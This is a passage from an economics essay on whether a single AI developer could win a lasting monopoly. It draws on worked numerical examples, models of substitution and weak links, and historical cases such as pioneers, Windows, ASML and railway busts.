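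Data can create a similar loop. A developer whose model has many users collects many records of what worked and can use them to train the next version. Whether this widens the leader's advantage depends on how fast the value of extra data declines. Suppose a model's accuracy rises by one point each time its developer doubles its stock of useful conversations. The leader has ten million and the follower has one million. If both collect another million, the follower gains one point and the leader gains about a seventh of a point. If the leader has ten times as many users and collects ten million while the follower collects one million, both gain one point and the gap stays the same. But Korinek and Vipra add that user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models.

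*Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) surveys the theory of data and competition. Gans distinguishes the data that developers use to train AI from the data that AI needs for each prediction, such as a shop's sales that morning. Training data mainly affects who can enter the market, while input data affects the quality and cost of the service. Gans concludes that lasting market power depends above all on whether firms can trade data with one another.

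A developer can sell a copy of its data and still keep the original. But *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)*, a summary of the survey, notes that an incumbent may refuse to sell at any price, because the buyer would become a stronger rival. An entrant would then have to get data from another owner, such as a publisher, or generate artificial data, for which it would need more chips.

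Switching costs can keep customers from moving to a cheaper model. Suppose a bank would have to spend $2 million on testing and new software to switch to a rival's model that would save it $500,000 a year. The move would take four years to pay for itself, by which time both models would be obsolete. The bank therefore stays, and its supplier can raise the price somewhat without losing it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-period model in which the company that builds an application learns to adapt the first developer's model more cheaply as people use it. That experience gives the first developer an advantage when an entrant arrives in the second period. The size of the advantage depends on how much of the experience would carry over to another model.

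Switching costs can help sustain several developers as well as a monopoly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that if customers could move freely between developers, price competition would remove all the gains from serving them and the developers would leave the market. If switching is somewhat difficult, several developers can each keep enough customers at a high enough price to pay for training. Switching costs favour a single winner mainly when one firm signs up most of the customers before the others arrive. They are more likely to preserve an oligopoly when customers are still choosing or use two suppliers from the start.

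The essay *unit economics vs the singularity* attributes the high profits of ordinary software companies to their customers' high switching costs, and predicts that AI developers' customers will face lower ones. While models improve quickly, a developer can earn money from being ahead. If progress slows, its rivals catch up through distillation and undercut its prices. A plateau in AI progress is therefore a reason to worry less about one developer's technical lead and more about whether any developer can afford to keep training models.

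### Scarce chips and people

The supply of chips and skilled staff can reduce the number of firms further. Take the market with a fixed cost of 1,600, in which two developers just break even. Without improving its model, one developer reserves the cheapest computing capacity for the next two years, which raises the other's running cost from 30 to 60 a unit. Before fixed costs, the first developer's earnings rise from 1,600 to 2,500 and its rival's fall to 400. The rival can no longer cover its fixed cost and closes, and the first developer's earnings before fixed costs then rise to 3,600.

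Suppliers may not allow a single AI developer to take the whole market. In early 2024, an analyst estimated that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for AI data-centre processors. A chipmaker in that position has good reason to want several customers, since a single large buyer could bargain its prices down. Nvidia had invested in OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, among others. In October 2024, OpenAI tried to limit such support by insisting that investors in its new funding round, including Nvidia, not invest in its rivals.

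Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers tend to gather at the leading firms because they want computing power and able colleagues. A new developer has to pay them extra to move. But the firm they leave then has fewer researchers, so expensive talent limits the total number of serious developers more than it guarantees the leader's place among them.

### Selling the model or using it

Whether a monopoly over AI models would spread to other industries depends on whether the developer sells access to its best model or keeps it for its own services. Keeping the model is more profitable if the profits from those services, after the costs of staff, licences and marketing, exceed the earnings from selling access minus the profit lost by helping competitors.

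A developer with no rivals often gains nothing by entering its customers' industry. Suppose the price of a legal case is again 150 minus the number of cases, and each case costs 30 to handle with the model's help. Many law firms compete, so they charge clients only what it costs them to handle a case. The developer earns the most by charging the firms 60 per case. Clients then pay 90 and bring 60 cases, and the developer earns 3,600. If it replaced the law firms and served clients itself, it would also charge 90 and earn 3,600.

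The answer changes if the developer is better or worse at the work than its customers. If it could handle a case for 10, it would earn 4,900 by taking over. If its lack of reputation and experienced lawyers raised the cost to 50, it would earn only 2,500. An electricity company sells electricity to bakers but doesn't bake bread itself, because it would probably be bad at baking.

The outcome also depends on how competitive the customers' industry already is. If one law firm had a monopoly over legal work, the developer would add its margin to the price and the law firm would then add another. The developer would still charge 60, but clients would pay 120 and bring only 30 cases. The developer would earn 1,800 and the law firm 900. If they merged, they would charge clients 90 and earn a combined 3,600. Korinek and Vipra mention removing the double margin as a benefit of vertical integration,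 since clients pay less. A developer that wants to expand would therefore gain most by buying into industries that are already concentrated.

When a rival is close behind, the size of the developer's lead limits how much it can earn from either approach. If law firms can handle a case for 40 using another company's model, the leader can charge them at most 10 per case for its own. Clients then pay 40 per case and bring 110 cases, so the leader earns 1,100. It would earn the same amount by entering the legal market itself and matching the price of 40.

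Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter commentary, argues that developers might hold back their best models when they have a narrow lead. Developers with a long lead would sell access at a high margin, and developers that were nearly tied would compete on the products they built. A developer slightly ahead could use its best model to build products that competitors could not yet match. This would work only if customers stayed with those products after competitors' models caught up. If a developer with a four-month lead sells access, it can charge higher fees for four months. If it spends those months building accounting software that companies then find hard to replace, it may profit from the lead for years.

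The commentary acknowledges that holding back would probably destroy much of a developer's revenue from selling access. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejecting the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

Selling access to a model can also help competitors, who may distill it or use it to speed up their research. Suppose selling access to lawyers would bring in $6 billion, while the developer's own legal service would bring in $8 billion but cost $4 billion to build and run, leaving $4 billion. Selling access would earn more. But if it also let competitors copy enough to cost the developer $3 billion in later business, it would leave only $3 billion, and keeping the model would earn more. A legal service reveals less to competitors because clients see a finished contract and can't put millions of questions to the model behind it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025)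 argues that firms in a winner-take-all market may have little reason to release a highly capable system until they have a "champion", since a release would let competitors use it too.

AI researchers have given similar reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep models that could do AI research internal, and a fifth expected developers to release them. Researchers mentioned the risk of helping competitors in 12 interviews and scarce computing power in ten, since a developer cannot use the same computing power for its own research while serving customers with it. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries.

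Financial pressure to release models came up just as often, in ten interviews. A startup founder said that developers needed to raise another $20 billion every year and had to show investors growing revenue. The sample was small, since only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues approached took part. The question was also about AI research, and a developer could keep a model for its own researchers without intending to enter other industries, such as law.

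Developers also have options between selling freely and keeping the model to themselves, such as selling early access, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley. In the legal example, a single law firm with exclusive use of the better model would gain up to 1,100 over its competitors. The law firm would take the market, but the developer could auction the exclusive right and collect most of the profit without hiring a lawyer.

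A developer could also sell access to everyone but give its own application better service, a strategy modeled in *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026). Slower or less reliable access makes competing applications worse, which sends some users to the developer's own, but it also drives away companies that would have paid for access. Favoring its own application is more profitable when the developer earns a high margin on it and the AI model accounts for much of an application's quality. It is less profitable when the price of access is high or customers leave readily. Besanson's measure of the service gap also includes improvements to the developer's own application, so a gap alone would not prove that the developer had made service worse for competitors.

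Besanson treats restricted access to the most capable models separately, and expects it to be more durable because competition among ordinary models does not erode it. His example is Anthropic, which in April 2026 released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. His economic model includes only one developer, however, and he acknowledges that software for moving work between developers' models would weaken the incentive to discriminate.

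A monopoly in AI can harm other industries even if the developer never enters them. If every accountant needs the model, its price becomes part of the price of accounting. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study a country that imports its AI. They find that workers displaced by AI can lose from lower real wages when AI is cheap, and lose again if a powerful seller then raises its price. Accountants in such a country would still compete with one another, but some of their clients' money would go abroad.

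To end competition across the economy, a developer would have to earn more in industry after industry by using its model itself than by selling access to it. It would also have to enter those industries before its rivals caught up. If it needs three years to acquire the licences, staff and customers for a new industry and its rivals are four months behind, the established firms will be able to buy an equally good model long before the developer is ready to compete.

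## Models in which other inputs limit the leader

Extra AI is worth less and less if its complements stay scarce. For example, once a builder has a good AI-drawn plan for every plot of land, more plans are worth very little, and landowners can charge more for their plots. Economists who doubt that AI will transform growth quickly often reason this way, and scarce complements also seem to limit how far one AI developer could pull ahead.

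### An example with two inputs

Suppose a firm uses two inputs, AI (A) and everything that AI cannot replace (B). It starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output, and the two inputs have equal weight. The gain from more AI depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another. If AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other input, and firms respond by using 0.5 per cent more AI per unit of that input, the elasticity is 0.5. Output is

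Y = [½·A^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½·B^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0.5, the formula for output simplifies to 2AB/(A + B), where A is the amount of AI and B is the amount of other inputs. If B stays at 1, output is 1.82 with ten units of AI and 1.98 with a hundred, and it never reaches 2 however much AI is added.

The table compares a leader with 100 units of AI to a rival with 10, holding B at 1. The last column gives the share of the rival's income that goes to AI suppliers if, under competition, each input earns what its last unit adds to output.

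| Elasticity of substitution | Rival's output | Leader's output | Leader's output relative to rival's | AI's share of rival's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 1.09 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 3.16 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | 6.98 | 76% |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | 9.18 | 91% |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs is 0.5, a leader with ten times as much AI as its rival produces only 9 per cent more. If they are perfect substitutes, it produces about nine times as much. People who agree about the technology may therefore disagree about whether a technical lead would give a firm economic dominance only because they assume different elasticities.

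The value of a tenfold advantage also depends on how much AI the firms already have. At an elasticity of 0.5, a firm with ten units of AI produces 82 per cent more than a firm with one, but a tenfold advantage loses most of its value when both firms have plenty.

Abundance also hurts the suppliers of AI. At an elasticity of 0.5, they earn half of an output of 1 when the firm uses one unit of AI, and 9 per cent of an output of 1.82 when it uses ten, so their earnings fall to a third of what they were. A monopolist could avoid this by selling less. If it charged a single price, it would earn the most in this example by selling just one unit.

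### Weak links in economic growth

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends the argument to a whole economy. In its model, production consists of many tasks, and firms can assign each one to people or machines. Machines can replace people perfectly within a task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Even if every task but one had unlimited output, total output could not exceed that of the remaining task, which the paper calls a weak link.

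AI may be a perfect substitute for a human programmer even though programming is a poor substitute for nursing. The outcome then depends on how many tasks remain for people.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour that mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat these as upper limits because firms can also move tasks from people to machines. They also note that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5.

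The effect of unlimited productivity on some tasks depends on the share of income, s, that those tasks account for at the start. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. Unlimited cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Even unlimited productivity on tasks worth 95 per cent of income would multiply output by only 3.6 if σ is 0.3, compared with 20 if σ is 0.5.

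Each of these calculations holds the set of automated tasks fixed. According to Jones and Tonetti, most past growth came from automating more tasks, and at least 87 per cent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. The figure is rough because they got their automation rates by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement".

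In their simulations of the future, automation also speeds up the research that leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. No real economy could have infinite incomes, but the result shows that weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it. In the model, growth explodes only once automation removes the last weak links.

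Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that the large gains will come only once machines can do the vast majority of these tasks. He notes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's commentary on the essay's published version, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that Jones readily accepts rapid progress in AI itself.

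*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers largely to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks. Some critics accept the bottlenecks but expect them to disappear sooner. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects earlier automation and therefore predicts annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario.

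There are also theoretical reasons to expect bottlenecks to shrink, since firms have a strong incentive to invest in the weak links that hold back everything else. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, machines improve at those tasks, and the economy approaches full automation even though the tasks are complements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

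The elasticity may change. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, uses a single constant for how well AI and human labour substitute for each other, but according to its documentation, the real pattern is probably more complex and will change. A robot that can lay bricks would make AI a better substitute for a bricklayer than it is today, but not a better substitute for land.

### Slow growth and a large lead

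A scarce input limits how much every firm can produce, but it limits one firm's lead only if that firm cannot get more of the input than its rivals can. The rate of growth does not show whether one firm will win, although critics of the winner-take-all view often infer continued competition from slow growth, and its defenders often infer a single winner from explosive growth. For example, if every firm had the same excellent AI and robots, output could grow enormously without any firm leading.

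The two-input example can also produce the opposite case, a large lead without much growth. Suppose the elasticity is still 0.5, the leader has 100 units of AI, its rival has 10, and each owns one unit of the scarce input. Without trade, the leader produces 1.98 and the rival 1.82. An extra unit of the scarce input is worth more to the leader, so if the two can trade it, the leader buys from the rival until it holds 1.82 of the two units. The leader then produces 3.57 and the rival 0.36, a ratio of ten to one, but their combined output is only 3 per cent higher than before.

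The leader produces ten times as much as its rival but earns only about 3 per cent more. Competition for the scarce input pushes its price up to 1.93 a unit, and after the leader pays its rival, the leader's income is 1.99 and the rival's is 1.94.

The leader earns more if it buys the scarce input early. When both firms had one unit of AI, that input was worth only 0.50 a unit. If the leader bought the same amount at that price, before its rival knew how valuable the input would become, the leader's income would be 3.16 and the rival's 0.77. The leader would earn about four times as much as its rival, with technology and production unchanged.

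The leader could also build more of the scarce input. With three units of it and 100 of AI, the leader would produce 5.83, a little over three times the rival's output, even if the rival kept its one unit. This is probably the strongest reply to the argument from complements, since AI that can design and run robot factories would let the leader manufacture many scarce inputs. But the lead would last only if the leader built the robots before rivals could buy similar ones. Some complements, such as land and legal permission, would stay scarce however good the robots became.

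Weak links may even help an aggressor. Jones notes that damage to one link can do great harm, and that someone could misuse an AI skilled at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A developer that could disable a rival's power supply would gain a lead over that rival without increasing its own output.

### Who profits from an invention

Inventors faced this problem long before AI. David Teece, an economist at Berkeley, published the standard account in 1986 and later revised it as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. He starts with the British company EMI, which invented the CAT scanner, a machine that combines X-ray images into a cross-section of the body. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. By the time its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, EMI had lost the lead in the market,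 and it soon left the business.

The scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training, support and servicing that EMI was poorly placed to provide. Its competitors General Electric and Technicare already had sales staff, service networks and good reputations with hospitals. They could also take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. New federal limits on hospital spending then shrank the market, adding to EMI's problems. Teece thinks EMI could probably have avoided the outcome by forming a partnership with an established company such as Siemens.

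In Teece's account, who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can imitate it and on who owns the complements, the other assets needed to sell it. If patents or secrecy prevent imitation, the inventor has time to build or buy these assets. If imitation is easy, the advantage goes to firms that already own specialised complements, which are fitted to the invention and can't be replaced quickly. A firm with a complete monopoly over such an asset could conceivably take all the profit. Ordinary equipment gives its owner no such power, because the inventor can get it elsewhere.

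Teece also explains that an inventor can win by buying up the complements before announcing the invention, as the leader did in the example by paying 0.50 a unit. But the inventor may lack the time or the money, and building a specialised asset makes little sense if imitators can build it faster and more cheaply. A contract with a complement's owner is quicker, though the owner may learn the technology and become a competitor.

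Besides keeping an AI developer's technology from rivals, secrecy therefore keeps the owners of complements from raising their prices. But a developer would find it hard to buy hospitals or factories across the economy unnoticed, and its own announcements about AGI would give their owners a reason to hold out for higher prices.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's framework to generative AI and expect an oligopoly. In a comment, Gans interprets the paper as predicting that an existing large firm will win. A start-up with the best model may depend on a technology giant for computing power and access to customers, and the giant may end up with most of the profit. Complements can therefore strengthen concentration as well as limit it. Azoulay and colleagues suggest policies that would give more firms access to these assets, and they see some hope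 in a "rogue" giant that supports open models to weaken its rivals.

Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, a newsletter commentary, predicts that much of the profit will go to AI developers' customers. It compares the developers to railway companies and argues that firms with proprietary data or strong customer relationships could benefit from AI as Standard Oil and the retailer Sears did from the railways. It assumes that AI models are hard to protect and easy to learn from. If a leader could keep its methods secret for several years, it would have the advantage under Teece's framework.

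### How quickly people adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion, and emphasises the large gap between a capable model and a useful product. A review in the online journal Jotwell illustrates the stages with legal work. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion. Each stage takes time, and a faster model speeds up only some of them.

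Suppose one developer's model raises the output of the firms that use it by 50 per cent, and a rival's raises it by 40 per cent. If 10 per cent of each developer's potential customers have adopted its model, the leader's potential customers together produce about 1 per cent more than the rival's. If all of them have adopted it, the difference is about 7 per cent.

Slow adoption mostly delays the leader's gains, while an elasticity below 1 caps them. Even with instant access to AI tools, people and organisations still need time to integrate them, according to daily.dev's summary of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's later reply to critics.

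Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that people remain in charge of adoption. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, they expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI, and they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. An AI that could redesign and run a company would need far less help from existing managers. A developer could also start new companies around its model without waiting for old ones to reorganise, although these companies would still need customers and permits. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt they can find much middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change co-written by Kokotajlo, because the two sides make such different assumptions about how technology affects society.

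### Imperfect substitution in the RAND model

The main RAND model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which makes it easy for the leader to turn more AI into more output. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption. If a is the amount of AI labour per person and η is its productivity, the effective labour per person is

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

Human labour now takes the place of the scarce input. When AI deployment rises by 1 per cent, effective labour rises by s per cent, where s = (ηa)^ε/(1 + (ηa)^ε). With an elasticity of substitution of 2 (ε = 0.5), s is 0.50 when ηa is 1, 0.76 when it is 10, and 0.91 when it is 100. The need for human labour therefore weakens the feedback from deployment early on, but this effect fades as AI takes over more of the work. Sytsma concludes that there is "no globally valid claim" that imperfect substitution makes a lead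 more or less decisive.

However, Sytsma's appendix covers only elasticities above 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01, so the damping grows as AI spreads. A bloc with ten times as much AI per person as its rival would again get only 9 per cent more effective labour if both already had plenty of AI.

Even then, the leader could still gain a decisive economic advantage in the model, because better technology multiplies the output of people as well as AI. If the leader's technology were three times as good, its income per person would be about 3.3 times the follower's, even though the gain from deployment is limited to 9 per cent. A self-reinforcing technology gap would also keep growing, because its growth does not depend on deployment.

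Much therefore depends on whether better AI makes people more productive in the tasks they still do. Sytsma acknowledges that improvements specific to AI may differ from general technological progress. If they improved only the AI's work, they would raise η and be subject to the same limit as extra deployment.

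## What earlier technologies show about leaders and followers

The models rely on guesses for several quantities, including how much of an invention's value the inventor keeps, how long a lead lasts and how quickly customers reorganise around a new technology. Economists and historians have measured all of these for earlier technologies, though none of their cases closely resembles AI.

### How much innovators keep

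In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the benefit of new technology went to the firms that introduced it. He studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that consumers got almost all of it. Innovators kept about 2.2 per cent, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER's summary of the research. Their share started at about 7 per cent and then declined. For example, if the share starts at 7 per cent and shrinks by a fifth every year, innovators keep 2.2 per cent of the total benefit, with future benefits discounted at 9 per cent a year.

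Nordhaus used this estimate to test the share prices of the dot-com boom. He supposed that productivity growth in the "new economy", then about 5 per cent of output, had risen from 5 to 15 per cent a year. If its firms kept 90 per cent of the benefit, their value would rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Scaling this down to a share of 2.2 per cent gives a rise of only about $150 billion. Investors can therefore be right about a technology but badly wrong about who will profit from it, so high valuations of AI developers are weak evidence that one of them will capture most of the gains.

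The estimate covers only the split of the benefit between innovators and customers, so a single firm could still collect the innovators' whole share. If AI added $3 trillion a year to the American economy, the innovators' 2.2 per cent would be $66 billion, which could support one very rich developer or several smaller ones. Innovators' profits also have to cover their failures. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), an article from a technology policy think tank, reports that only 13.8 per cent of drugs entering clinical trials win approval, or about six failures for every success.

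### Pioneers and early leaders

For years, marketing researchers believed that the first firm in a market usually kept a large share of it, about 30 per cent on average. But their data were flawed because they covered only surviving firms and relied on firms' descriptions of themselves. In one widely used database, 52 per cent of businesses claimed to be pioneers.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 50 product categories and could calculate results for 36. They used articles and books, preferring those written while each market was forming. A 1959 magazine article about Xerox's entry into copying machines, for instance, mentioned some 30 existing manufacturers, though many people think of Xerox as the pioneer. They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell a product of a given kind, and an early leader as the firm with the largest share while sales were first growing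 quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Brand had left the market | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered 13 years after pioneers on average, or five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. In those newer markets, the typical pioneer led for only five years. The failure rate for pioneers was 67 per cent in durable goods, such as video recorders, and 28 per cent in goods like soap. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. A small company called MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975. IBM entered six years later and became the leader.

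Golder and Tellis chose some of their categories because they contained famous pioneers or long-lived brands, so pioneers in general may have done even worse. But an early leader was by definition already winning, which explains part of its later success. The study is good evidence against the idea that whoever comes first wins, but much weaker evidence against the idea that whoever leads once a market takes off will keep leading.

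OpenAI could be a pioneer or an early leader, depending on how the product is defined. If the product is a chatbot, others sold one long before ChatGPT, and OpenAI is an early leader. If it is access to a large language model, which OpenAI began selling in 2020, OpenAI was arguably the pioneer. Golder and Tellis measured market share, not profit, so some pioneers may have made good money before they left the market.

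Later studies suggest that a pioneer's survival depends partly on the type of product. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral thesis on industrial goods, found that pioneers survived better than early followers when the product was an incremental improvement, but not when it was really new. *First in, First out?* (2004) found that pioneers of radical or technology-intensive products lasted longer when network effects were stronger. AI models are both radical and technology-intensive, so a pioneer's prospects may depend on whether network effects develop around them.

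Market leaders, whether or not they were pioneers, have often kept their position for decades. ARF's *Key Elements of Long-Term Market Leadership* summarises research by Golder, Irwin and Mitra on 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leading brands lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product, and they almost never regained it. Even 12 years is longer than the transformer has existed, since it dates from 2017. A developer could therefore lose its lead as fast as a typical brand and still lead for most of the period that people worry about.

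### How long adoption takes

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends this work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and finds an average delay of 41 years. The delay was 51 years for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks.

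The speed-up is probably real but smaller than it appears from these figures. Fink and colleagues count 4G from its commercial launch in 2009, but solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954, long before anyone could sell much solar electricity. For 4G, they also count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. And a technology launched in 2009 is too new to show a delay of 40 years.

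These are delays between countries, but rival developers may copy one another much faster. A model sold over the internet can reach most countries on the day of its release. Changing how organisations work takes longer, and the usual historical comparison for this is the electric motor.

In 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive capacity in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. In a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, David explains that owners could not profitably replace steam- and water-powered plants that still worked. If factories last 40 years and owners electrify only when they rebuild, half will be electric after 20 years, however good the motors are.

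Many factory owners first used electricity to turn the old central drive shaft. The larger gains came in the 1920s, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work. A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged office may be at the first stage. However, it has no steam engine to write off, so the larger gains could come sooner. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later paper, defends the comparison between electricity and computers against sceptics who think the two have little in common.

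The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied similar reasoning to nations in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that countries rose more by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries than by dominating the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States gained more by using machine tools throughout its manufacturing, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, while American firms used computers more widely.

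Ding's main cases are few, and American growth also had other causes, such as a large domestic market and plentiful resources. If he is right, the country that gains most from AI may not be home to the best developer. That developer could still monopolise the sale of AI, since every industry that adopts it could buy from the same firm.

### Leaders that lasted

Several digital markets ended up with one or two dominant firms. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* cites internet search, cloud computing, smartphone apps and social media as examples, and describes a price war among AI developers as a bet that the survivors will dominate in the same way.

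Google entered search in 1998, after AltaVista, Lycos and others. Its engine was better, and its scale then helped it stay ahead because it could learn from billions of queries which results people chose. Google also paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine, spending more than $26 billion on such deals in 2021. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. AI developers could also buy default positions on phones, but they gain less from each extra user's data than Google did.

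Microsoft's Windows had a different protection, because a rival had to attract software companies and users at the same time. Companies wrote programs for Windows because most people used it, and people chose Windows because it had the most programs. Windows has led on personal computers for more than three decades, but Microsoft failed to carry that lead over to smartphones, where Apple and Google built their own systems. Most AI models accept requests in ordinary language, so customers can often try a second model without rewriting much, unless they rely on tools that work with only one model.

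The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the most advanced processors. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and engineers learn much of the skill of running it by practice and cannot fully write it down. These barriers kept newcomers out while Intel led chipmaking for decades, but delays to a new manufacturing process in the 2010s let TSMC, an established rival, pass it.

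The Dutch company ASML has the strongest position of all, as the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It spent about two decades developing them with specialised suppliers, such as the maker of their near-perfect mirrors, while its Japanese rivals gave up. Training an AI model also takes tacit knowledge and a great deal of money, but the result is easier to copy. A rival can imitate a model by asking it millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Someone who stole a trained model could run it the same week on rented computers, while someone who stole ASML's blueprints would still lack the suppliers.

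ASML's monopoly has not spread to the rest of the chip industry. ASML sells machines to competing chipmakers, TSMC sells chips to competing designers, and Nvidia, which depends on both, became worth more than either. TSMC would risk losing its customers if it competed with them, and neither TSMC nor ASML has the skills to do everything its customers do. An AI developer might overcome the lack of skills by having its AI do the work, but it would still risk losing customers by competing with them.

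The law can also protect a leader. Golder and Tellis count the Bell telephone company among only four pioneers that still led their markets. Bell came to dominate only after settling a patent dispute with Western Union, to which it paid 20 per cent of its revenue for 17 years. Its successor, AT&T, ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, and Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026), a blog post, says that AT&T held back competing long-distance services. Persuasion notes that AI developers have no comparable patents. But a strict licensing system for advanced AI could give existing developers some of the same protection, even if its purpose were safety.

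### How a railway bust concentrated ownership

Railways became concentrated even though no company had much better trains. EconoFact describes how entrepreneurs usually borrow heavily to build a network before their rivals do, together build far more than customers need, and then go bankrupt. Fortune (2026) counts three such booms and busts in the United States between 1869 and 1896. At the height of the largest boom, in the early 1870s, railway construction took nearly 5 per cent of national output.

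Railway tracks remained usable after the companies that built them went bankrupt. If a line cost $100 million to build and a buyer gets it out of bankruptcy for $30 million, the buyer can charge less than a competitor that still has to repay the full cost of its own line, and may be able to buy that line next. CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that the banker J. P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt railways after the panic of 1873, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of US railway mileage. Third Bit recounts that Britain's railway mania of the 1840s also ended in a few large regional monopolies.

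Tom Wheeler warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a similar bust could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. Spending on the two technologies is comparable in scale. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63 per cent of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24 per cent for railways from 1870 to 1890.

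In a bust, the firm with the best model may not survive. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon have large profits from other businesses, while a specialist developer depends on investors. A technical leader that ran out of money could be bought by a company with a weaker model and more cash. The cloud companies already own stakes in several developers, and *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) argues that these ties could spread one firm's failure to the others.

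AI assets would be worth less to a buyer than railway tracks, which last for decades. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and models even sooner, so the buyer would mainly gain buildings, power connections and staff. CITP suggests that open-weight models could survive a crash as assets for later innovators. Even a few surviving developers would have to compete for the same customers, because an AI customer can buy from a developer on another continent, while a farmer in Kansas might have had only one railway within reach.

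Governments responded slowly to the railways. Congress created a federal railway regulator in 1887, 14 years after the panic of 1873, and the Supreme Court broke up one of the largest railway combinations in 1904. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets.

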